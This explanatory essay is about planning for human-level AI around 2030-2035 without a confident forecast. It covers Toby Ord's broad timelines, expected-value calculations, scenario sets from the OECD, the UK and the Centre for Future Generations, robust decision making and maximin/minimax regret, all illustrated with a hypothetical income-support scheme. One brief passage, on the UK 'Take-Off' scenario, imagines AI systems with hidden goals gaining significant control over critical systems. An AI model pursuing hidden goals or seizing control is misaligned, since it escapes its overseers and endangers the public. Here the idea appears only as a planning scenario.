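# Planning for human-level AI by 2030 to 2035 without a confident forecast

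## What it means to plan for a plausible date

Human-level AI is AI that does almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Some of the people building it expect it within a few years, other specialists expect it decades from now, and nobody has a forecasting method with a good enough record to settle the question. Governments, firms and research funders still have to make decisions now whose value depends on when human-level AI arrives, so they have to plan under uncertainty.

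Suppose that in late 2026 a finance ministry's officials propose a new income-support system for people who lose their jobs to AI. The legislation, payment records and staff would take five years to put in place, so a system begun now would open in late 2031. The minister asks when human-level AI will come, and the honest answers range from next year to after 2050. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI soon, has an 80% interval that starts in 2027 and ends somewhere past 2050, according to the probability distribution reproduced in Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026).

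Some governments are already considering how to support workers displaced by AI. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, told reporters at an AI summit in Dublin that it was still undecided whether state help would go beyond training to welfare payments, according to LBC's *Government does not ‘envisage’ public sector job displacement because of AI* (2026). China has gone further. *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026) describes State Council guidelines that encourage firms to give staff a buffer period when they introduce AI on a large scale, and that call for unemployment insurance payments to eligible workers who lose their jobs. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) estimates the cost of an insurance scheme for the United States.

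The five years matter because a ministry can't improvise such a system. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that labour policy can mostly follow observed job losses, but that the machinery has to exist beforehand: room in the budget, retraining places, benefits that move with the worker. (Language models drafted most of their report, which the research organisation RAND published; the researchers directed and checked the text.)

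### Human-level AI and transformative AI

Forecast dates differ partly because people are forecasting different things. Some forecasts are for human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence or AGI, and others are for *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effects change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compare his definition with three others in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They favour a term based on effects because AI might upend society without matching human cognition.

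Kokotajlo's dates are for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's dates are for AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with humanity's, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A developer could in principle meet Kokotajlo's threshold internally, while Ord's also requires that research in the wider world has sped up.

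So one person can give two dates without contradiction. Ord offered a reason to Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*: a system that became superintelligent in a data centre might resemble a dazzling new graduate, better than any rival for an entry-level post and still short of the experience and trust that running a large company takes. He guesses that the gap before senior-level work could be anything from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Someone who expects the brilliant system at the start of 2031 might then expect senior work from it later that year, or in 2051. (Read strictly, Kokotajlo's definition already includes the cognitive side of senior work, so some of this lag would push back human-level AI too.)

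Transformative AI could also come before human-level AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations without spreading through the economy the way electricity did. A fairly narrow AI could be transformative in a similar way, but on a larger scale.

Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. First a system with the ability exists, then products and workplaces adopt it, and later still productivity, jobs or security change measurably. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. No one knows how long the gap between the first and last stages will be. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Neither case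 is a close guide, since opening an account is much easier than reorganising a firm. The ministry cares about when jobs are lost, which may come well after the headline date for AGI.

Looser usage makes comparison even harder. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists definitions of transformative impact that range from the reorganisation of an industry to a new industrial revolution, and mentions a Microsoft threshold of $100 billion in profit. The choice of definition also affects advice. In 2024 wargames cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they thought they had.

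Ord's own threshold is vague. A commenter complained about this in the Effective Altruism Forum's thread on *Broad Timelines*, asking how anyone would tell a permanently unemployable person from an unemployed one. The reply, apparently from Ord, agreed that it was vague but argued that a more precise definition wouldn't serve the purpose, which is to know the date by which one's work must have had its effect. That seems fair for planning a career, but it is less useful to a ministry, which has to write benefit rules around a condition that a clerk can check.

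### Prediction, forecast and planning assumption

"Human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2032" is a prediction, and it is false if no such system exists when 2033 begins. Slow progress before then makes it look less likely but doesn't refute it. The test works only if the predictor commits in advance to a definition of human-level AI.

"There is a 40% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032" is a forecast that no single outcome can prove or refute. If 2033 begins without human-level AI, the forecaster will have given that outcome a 60% chance. A rival who put the chance of arrival at 5% will have given it 95%, so the result would favour the rival by a ratio of 95 to 60, or about 1.6. If the AI does arrive by then, the result would favour the forecaster by 40 to 5, a factor of eight. Either result should shift an onlooker's trust somewhat.

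The usual way to test a forecaster is to collect many of their forecasts and check whether events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. Nobody can run this test for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI, and that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' dates were indistinguishable from the non-experts'. A critic can still challenge a forecast's inputs by showing that a trend behind it has broken, or that its probabilities are inconsistent, such as 40% by 2032 but 35% by 2035. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones.

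"It could happen by 2032 and we should be ready" is a planning assumption. It claims that the date is plausible and that preparing for it is worthwhile. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, that won't prove the assumption wrong, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that the insurance was a waste. Someone could refute it by showing that the date is too improbable to affect a sensible plan, that the preparation wouldn't work or would cost more than it is worth, or that the ministry could safely wait because clear warning would come more than five years ahead.

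Defence ministries routinely work this way. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Because this claim includes no date, it can't be disproved by the passing of any particular year, which is convenient for its supporters and a reason to press them on what their measures cost.

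People confuse the three kinds of claim. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, described one early scenario as an illustration, but many media outlets reported it as a precise prediction. Ord, writing for Forethought, expects critics to treat the whole view as discredited once 2027 has passed. He is more critical of ministers who hear that experts don't know the date and then pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. In the interview with Wiblin, he adds that the town should prepare an evacuation plan in case it has one year and start earthworks to divert the lava in case it has ten.

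### Expected value, risk and deep uncertainty

The standard way to value readiness is to calculate its expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ministry's system costs 2 billion to build and would save 20 billion, compared with improvising, if AI put very large numbers of people out of work. If the ministry's advisers estimate a 20% chance of such job losses, the expected saving is 0.20 × 20 = 4 billion, which leaves an expected gain of 2 billion after the cost of building.

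The five-year wait lowers this figure. If 5 of those 20 percentage points fall before late 2031, the system opens too late to help in those cases. The figure becomes 0.15 × 20 − 2 = 1 billion, which still favours building. The break-even chance is 2 ÷ 20 = 10%, so the ministry has to decide only whether the chance of a wave of job losses after the system opens is above or below 10%, not whether it is 15% or 50%.

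On the same figures, there is an 85% chance that the system never earns back its cost, because the job losses don't come or come too early. Ministers would hate that outcome, but the decision to build would still have been right given what they knew. Ord made a similar point about careers to Wiblin. He said the chance that AI overtakes a five-year project might cut the project's expected value by a fifth or even by half, but the project could still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. He thinks feeling foolish afterwards is a poor guide to whether one chose badly.

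The calculation needs numbers that people are willing to accept. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where there is no sound basis for stating them. An insurer with long records of house fires is dealing with risk.

*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The ministry could easily face all three disagreements. One adviser thinks firms will shed staff within two years of human-level AI, and another thinks it will take thirty. Their probabilities are 50% and 5%, on either side of the break-even point. They also weigh a wasted 2 billion differently against a year in which families have no support. More discussion may not help much. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament on existential risk in which skilled forecasters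 and subject specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate. They also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions, even when they work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

People disagree about whether to still use probabilities in such a case. One argument for using them is that a ministry that looks at these costs and declines to build is acting as if the chance were below 10%, whether or not it writes the figure down. One argument against is that an averaged figure of 27.5% would represent neither adviser's view and would hide their disagreement about how the economy works.

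### What an upper limit on impact can mean

The saving of 20 billion is also a guess, and it depends on how big a change the ministry has in mind. Karnofsky's definition sets a minimum but no maximum. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has spoken of ten times the industrial revolution. A planner has good reason to set an upper limit because, as Sarma and colleagues warn, the argument from catastrophe can justify almost any level of precautionary spending when taken to extremes. But an official who says "we plan for changes up to this size" could mean several things.

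The limit may be a convenience for planning. The ministry's tables have to end at some level of unemployment, and whoever drew them up never claimed that higher unemployment was impossible. Planners can set this kind of limit without evidence about AI, but they need to check that the cases beyond the last row wouldn't change their choice.

It may instead be a claim about what is possible, for instance that energy supply, or work that only people can do, will keep growth below a certain rate. Economists and engineers can use evidence to debate that claim. If it is wrong, the ministry has excluded the cases in which it most needed a plan.

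The limit may instead mark the point beyond which the best action no longer changes. At a 15% chance, building pays once the system would save more than 2 ÷ 0.15, or about 13.3 billion. The ministry builds whether the true saving is 20 billion or 2,000 billion, so its officials can stop arguing about the higher numbers without ruling them out. This holds only for the options being considered. If someone proposes a far more expensive scheme that makes sense only if half the workforce loses its jobs, the size of the change matters again.

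Trouble starts when a figure that someone chose for convenience turns up in a later document as a finding about what can happen.

### Where the positions divide

Ord would have the ministry spread its probability over many dates and contribute to a mix of measures that matches that spread. Another school would leave out probabilities and look for a policy that does acceptably well in every scenario considered. The public statement "We Must Act Now" calls for preparing immediately for the largest change. Those who see AI as a normal technology would plan for gradual change and adjust as its effects appear. The four positions differ on how likely human-level AI is by 2035, how large the economic change could be, whether an upper limit on that change affects the decision, and what a government gains or loses by waiting.

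## Spreading the probability over many dates

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, recommends spreading probability over many dates because he thinks most people shouldn't take sides between short and long timelines.

### The case for a wide distribution

In his Forethought essay, Ord starts from a persistent disagreement about AI timelines. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he called something similar almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps have changed their forecasts with the evidence. People with long timelines used to see no sign of human-level AI arriving within 30 years. Many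 of them now expect it in 10 or 20 years, which is still much later than Amodei does.

Anyone who holds a narrow range of dates despite this disagreement has to believe that the others are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly. Ord finds that unreasonable when the others are equals, because equals turn out to see more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all the evidence and rules of thumb they bring.

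Ord's second premise is that many of these experts hold wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for human-level AI peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050. Ord also reproduces 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The three curves have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlap a good deal despite very different medians. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

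Ord concludes that one should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away, or roughly 2029 to 2126. He still gave 2038 as his median in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

### One distribution, several dates

A newspaper could accurately report Kokotajlo's view as "2028", "2030" or "probably some time in the next 25 years". The first is the mode, the single most likely year. The second is the median, the date by which the probability reaches one half. The third is the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. The mode and median would coincide on a symmetrical curve, but these curves rise steeply and then tail off over decades, since AI can't arrive before today and could arrive very late. The median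 is therefore later than the mode, and the interval ends much later still.

A long tail can make a forecast's interval span decades even when the forecaster has quite definite views about the next ten years. Kokotajlo puts 76% of his probability before January 2037 and only 14% between then and the end of his interval in the 2050s. He could move that end to the 2080s without changing his median.

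Ord thinks a smart policymaker who discussed the curve with Kokotajlo would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, and that this would be a better summary than "four years", which most people would hear as three to five. He also suspects that part of the public dispute comes from people describing different parts of the same curve. Those who warn about AI stress that the world could change within a few years, because that would matter so much, while more conservative commentators stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely, and Ord accepts both claims.

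*AI 2027* shows how a scenario's date can be confused with a median forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland said the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. He added that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that detail makes any story less likely to come true. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the title kept the old date.

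### Hedging against early dates

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is the volcano mayor's mistake of picking the most convenient date. The other is to wait until the experts agree. He thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up before the events are upon us, and by then a government would be left with its bluntest and least effective options. (Whether waiting always costs that much depends on lead times and on how much warning there is, which a later section takes up.)

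His alternative begins with putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for transformative AI if it comes soon. Someone who sees a 20% chance of it arriving in the next five years might, for example, spend 30% of a budget preparing for that. He thinks governments do far too little of this hedging. Wiblin, who interviewed him, found it even stranger that some officials expect AI soon, yet this has almost no effect on what their governments do.

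Ord's advice to people who already work on AI risk is nearly the opposite. He thinks they already hedge strongly and may have slipped into betting on early arrival, though he admits he can't see everything they are working on. He wants the community as a whole to cover every plausible period, but he doesn't ask each person to hedge. Someone well placed to achieve something this year should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it.

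### The case for long projects

If transformative AI comes in 2035, the world will have had nine more years to change. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035 different companies may lead the field, China may have built its own chip industry under American export controls, and double-digit unemployment may have made voters willing to accept rules that look impossible today. Ord concludes that people should be more open to plans that wouldn't work in today's world, and less ready to give up their principles to please whoever holds power now.

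Some of the most valuable work also takes years to produce results. Ord's examples include founding a research field, training students and rising through a government department. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, and hundreds of people now work in it. Ord doesn't compare these successes with fields and organisations that failed, so they show that a long project can succeed very well but not how often it does.

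He once thought there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive in that time.

### Weighing an early project against a late one

The same calculation works for any pair of projects. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. (He calls the event transformative AI here, although Kokotajlo's curve is for human-level AI.) Suppose a project has full value if it matures before human-level AI arrives and none if it matures afterwards.

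| Project matures in | Chance that AI has already arrived | Chance of being in time | Value needed to match the 2029 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| January 2033 | 63% | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| January 2037 | 76% | 0.24 | 3.0 |

A funder choosing between policy briefings ready in January 2029 and a research institute ready in January 2033 should pick the institute only if it would do about twice as much good. Ord's own curve implies a smaller penalty for the later date. It puts the probability of AI arriving at 10% by early 2029, 20% by early 2031 and 50% by 2038. Linear interpolation between those points gives the briefings about a 90% chance of being ready in time and the institute about 70%, so the institute would have to do only 1.3 times as much good.

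The all-or-nothing assumption undervalues late projects. A working institute might still be useful after human-level AI arrives, and the finance ministry's income-support system only has to open before jobs are lost, which may be years after that. If a late project keeps half its value, the figures from Kokotajlo's curve become 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86 and 0.37 + 0.315 = 0.685, and the required advantage falls from 1.9 to about 1.3.

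Ord then adds a multiplier that favours early work. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so one more contribution counts for more today. If three times as many people are working on a problem by 2033, and the value of one more contribution falls in proportion, the required advantage rises from 1.9 to nearly 6. Ord says this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of being too late. Even so, he guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the runner-up. The multiplier also applies less to a project that brings new people into the field, since the project supplies some of the later workers.

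Cotton-Barratt (2015) formalised this reasoning in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (by 2035) with work aimed at the five decades after that. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of total effort. Each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra unit of work adds less when the total is larger. If AI comes soon, there will have been less time to work on safety, so an extra unit of work aimed at that case raises its chance of success by more.

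His first model multiplies three ratios, for which he collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimate was that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. Work aimed at early arrival was 1.5 times as well directed, since people can see more clearly what a nearby problem requires. Late arrival would receive 10 times as much work in total. The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on late arrival.

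That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed the reverse, that each field grows exponentially from the work it has already received. The value of work on early arrival relative to work on late arrival is then the 0.22 multiplied by the ratio of past work on the late case to past work on the early one. The median estimate of that ratio was 3, which gives 0.66 and makes work on late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion, that early arrival deserved more attention than it was getting.

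His colleagues' estimates varied too much to support a stronger conclusion. Multiplying all the lowest figures in the first model gives about 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. The inputs are also out of date. They made arrival by 2035 a fifth as likely as arrival in the following 50 years, but with Ord's median at 2038, the odds are close to even. That change would strengthen the case for early work in both models. However, if Ord is right that the AI risk community now concentrates on early dates, the late case may have become neglected.

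Cotton-Barratt built on an earlier article in which Ord recommended more effort on setting direction and on growth in the first decade. Detailed work on distant problems is more likely to be misdirected because those problems are hard to see clearly. This is consistent with the argument that 2035 will look very different. A researcher who believes that has good reason to train students now rather than draft regulations for 2035.

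### Whether disagreement requires a wide distribution

Ord's first premise applies only among peers. Someone who has found a specific mistake in the other side's arguments may reasonably give that side less weight, and philosophers dispute how far one should defer to an equally informed person who disagrees. Ord's second premise has exceptions too. Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" leaves very little probability for the decades after that. It would be odd to count Amodei as a peer whose view should widen everyone else's distribution while ignoring that his own is narrow.

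Even if both premises hold, they determine only how wide the distribution should be, not where its centre lies. Kokotajlo and Ord both have broad timelines, but the late project has to be 1.9 times as good on one curve and 1.3 times as good on the other. An equal mixture of the two curves gives about 1.5. A planner who thinks one of them is the better judge will want unequal weights, but the experts' disagreement doesn't determine what those weights should be. The curves also describe different events, so some of the gap between them may not be disagreement.

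Expert forecasts aren't independent of each other. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gives powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of around 6%, lists Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland among those who contributed comments or discussion. Forecasters who read each other's drafts and watch the same trends will tend to err in the same direction. If ten forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), their average would be about as informative as the average of 1.6 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6)).

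This supports Ord's conclusion but weakens one argument for it. A cluster of experts around one date is less reassuring than it looks, so a planner should use a wider distribution to allow for all of them being wrong in the same direction. The average of their medians also deserves less trust.

### Probabilities that keep moving

Over three months in early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group he works with. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The update also reports that Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that both men's medians for human-level AI became about a year and a half earlier. One forecaster who compared his own numbers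 with theirs in the comments soon corrected himself and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Group forecasts have moved even further. Ord notes that the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Opinion has also swung back and forth. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis put AGI three to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. Many experts' timelines then lengthened, but Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the mood had turned again by the time he published a video explaining why. He recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later.

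Some of these changes in forecasts may look worse from outside than they are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings in the press, and one summary of their record describes the shifts as gradual. In its next update, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly.

Good evidence should move a forecast, but a well-calibrated forecaster should expect only a limited amount of movement. For an event with probability p, the squared changes between now and the day the answer is known should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). For Kokotajlo's 28% by January 2029, that is about 0.20. A change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the sum, so he should expect the equivalent of about five such changes. Changing his forecast by that much every few months until 2029 would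 be too often, and would suggest that he was responding to the mood as well as the evidence.

A shift in the forecast can affect a decision much less than it affects the probability for a given date. If Kokotajlo's whole curve moved a year and a half earlier, the chance of human-level AI by January 2029 would rise from 28% to about 50%. But the institute's chance of being in time would also fall, from 0.37 to about 0.32, and it would have to be 1.6 times as good as the briefings instead of 1.9. If the curve moved a year and a half later, the required ratio would stay close to 2. In all of these cases, the institute is the better choice if it is expected to bring five times the benefit of the briefings, and the worse choice if it is expected to bring only 1.2 times.

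Funders whose estimates fall in between face a problem. A funder who thinks the institute would be 1.8 times as good would reject it on the original curve, approve it if the curve shifted earlier, and reject it again if the curve shifted back. Nobody can build a research institute on funding decisions that keep reversing. Such a funder could base the decision on the average of several past forecasts, or use a method that doesn't require probabilities. Ord advises people who take late dates seriously to spend less time on daily AI news.

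## Comparing policies across scenarios without probabilities

The finance ministry's two advisers put the chance of mass job losses at 50% and 5%. Even if they never agree on a number, they could agree on the circumstances in which the proposed income-support system would fail, such as job losses that start before it opens.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, and it doesn't need a probability. The ministry asks in which scenarios each policy fails, then looks for a policy whose failures it could accept. Sarma and colleagues add that a forecast alone often doesn't help a decision-maker, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance is of little use in judging whether a given measure would change that chance. They would use forecasts mainly to decide which scenarios to plan for.

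### Three sets of scenarios for AI

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty et al., February 2026), describes four scenarios for AI progress: it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper draws on published research, interviews with nine technical experts, and trends in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. If progress stalls, that length doubles once more and then stops growing. Doublings take 30% longer if progress slows and keep their current pace if it continues. If it accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. By mid-2030, AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates.

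Only the accelerating path reaches human-level AI by 2030. The experts mostly expected progress between the slowing and continuing paths, but all thought a wide range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four paths. The paths cover what AI systems can do, so a finance ministry would have to work out for itself how many jobs would be lost on each one.

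The evidence for the OECD's stalling path ends in October 2025, and the path quickly went out of date. By February 2026 the best systems could already manage software tasks of about 12 hours, according to figures from the research organisation METR cited in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Progress could still stall, but at a higher level, so a ministry using the OECD's scenarios should raise its lowest case.

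*AI Scenarios 2030* is the British government's own set of scenarios, published in June 2026. It updates a set from 2023, for which officials chose five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each. They removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13 of 32, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new version separates job losses from adoption, so it has six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate.

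In *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In *Take-Off*, it outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029, and AI systems with hidden goals have significant control over critical systems.

The two middle scenarios are the most instructive for the finance ministry. In *Augmented Growth*, legal, social and practical constraints keep people involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear. In *Transformation Economy*, AI of about the same ability displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030, and most of the profits go abroad, which could shrink the tax base that funds support for those workers. The income-support system would matter far more in *Transformation Economy*, but the ministry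 couldn't determine which scenario to expect from a better forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, looks more at power and security. The think tank reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed binding limits on development. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised its drafts with a panel of 20 experts.

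The resulting scenarios are *Plateau*, *Big AI*, *Diplomacy*, *Arms Race* and *Take-off*, each with two endings. *Plateau*, for example, can end with cheap AI that runs on people's own phones and laptops, or with criminals using freely available models for mass cyberattacks. The team dropped a rise of at least five percentage points in American unemployment as a factor because it reasoned that job losses depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The two middle British scenarios suggest that job losses also depend on many other things, so a finance ministry would have to put them back in as a factor.

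All three sets of scenarios range from a marked slowdown to AI that surpasses people, but the sets are not independent. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' set, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland. One of the OECD's nine interviewees came from the AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British set.

### Robust decision making

RAND analysts Lempert and Popper began developing a more systematic method in the early 1990s, while working separately on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. They consider an action robust if it can be expected to meet the decision-makers' goals reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, whatever future arrives. They and Steven Bankes set out the method, called robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

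*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends using models to test policies, rather than to describe the future analysts think most likely, as is usual. The analysts and decision-makers first list the policies, the uncertain factors, and the criteria for success. The analysts then run each policy through the model under many combinations of the uncertain factors (thousands to millions of runs, according to Lempert's slides on the method). They look for the conditions that each policy's failures have in common, revise the policy to deal with those conditions, and run everything again. They stop when the decision-makers can accept the remaining failures.

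The finance ministry could do a small version by hand. Suppose, with invented figures, that mass job losses might start in 2029, 2033 or 2037, and that having a system ready would save 1, 10 or 20 billion. These combine into nine futures, and a future with no mass job losses makes ten. As before, the system costs 2 billion to build and comes too late if the losses start in 2029. The cost of a policy is the ministry's spending on preparation plus any saving it misses, and ministers decide that a total of 10 billion or more counts as failure.

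Doing nothing fails in six of the ten futures, whenever the missed saving is 10 or 20 billion. Building the system fails in two, with totals of 12 and 22 billion, and in both, large job losses start in 2029. The ministry could therefore add a simple interim payment, ready by 2028, that costs another 1 billion and achieves half the saving until the full system opens. This would lower the totals for those two futures to 8 and 13 billion, leaving one failure. Ministers could accept that failure or pay for a better interim scheme and run the test again.

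The decision still depends on a probability, but robust decision making has narrowed the advisers' question to the chance that large job losses start early. The interim payment costs 1 billion. If it would save 5 billion when losses start early, it pays for itself on average only if that chance is above 20%, and if it would save 10 billion, the chance must be above 10%. The ministry's earlier estimate was 5%. On that figure the payment loses money on average, and ministers would be buying it as insurance against a bad outcome.

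Lempert's slides describe how analysts used algorithms to find the conditions in which Sacramento's 2016 regional transport plan was vulnerable. The plan was meant to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases. In AI policy, the Government Office for Science reports that British government departments have used its first set of AI scenarios to stress-test their policies. In this simpler exercise, officials work through how a policy would fare in each of five futures. The Office also reports regular demand for the scenarios, which suggests that officials find them useful but doesn't show that their decisions improved.

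Others want something closer to the full method. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. Its cheapest suggestion is a software model of the questions many AI governance think tanks share. *Rebooting AI Governance*, another LessWrong post, makes a similar case, arguing in part that AI policy has to deal with a technology and a society that affect each other.

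Building that model would be the hard part. Transport planners have decades of data on how people respond to new roads and fuel prices. Nobody has comparable data on what firms do when software can replace most of their office staff, which is what the ministry's advisers disagree about. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, favours using several models rather than one. The ministry could run one model in which firms shed staff within two years of human-level AI and another in which they take thirty. Using both would cover the advisers' disagreement, but not a mistake they share.

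### Maximin, minimax regret and sets of probabilities

When no policy is best in every scenario, the ministry needs a rule for choosing one. The table uses invented losses that combine the cost of preparing with the harm that preparation fails to prevent.

| Policy | Little change | One industrial revolution | Ten industrial revolutions | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
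| Modest preparation | 5 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Full mobilisation | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

Let L(a, s) be the loss from policy a in scenario s. The maximin rule, which goes back to Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), chooses the policy whose worst loss, max L(a, s) over all s, is smallest. (The name comes from the version with benefits instead of losses, which maximises the minimum benefit.) The worst losses are 100, 50 and 40, so a ministry that follows maximin mobilises.

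Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is the gap between a policy's loss and the smallest loss any available policy would give in the same scenario, or R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min L(b, s) over all policies b. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the table, the smallest losses in the three scenarios are 0, 15 and 20, so modest preparation has regrets of 5, 0 and 30, while mobilisation has regrets of 40, 5 and 0. A ministry that follows minimax regret chooses modest preparation, because its largest regret is 30, while mobilisation has a regret of 40 if the change never comes.

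Both rules can give odd results. If mobilisation cost 49 instead of 40 in the little-change scenario, a ministry using maximin would still choose it, even if everyone were nearly certain that little would change, because 49 is less than 50.

The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a different problem with minimax regret in 1954. Adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme with losses of 90, 60 and 5. Its largest regret is 90, so the ministry would never pick it. But the smallest loss in the largest scenario is now 5 instead of 20, which raises modest preparation's largest regret to 45. Mobilisation's stays at 40, so the ministry switches to mobilisation. A lobbyist who wanted that result could get it by proposing a more extreme plan.

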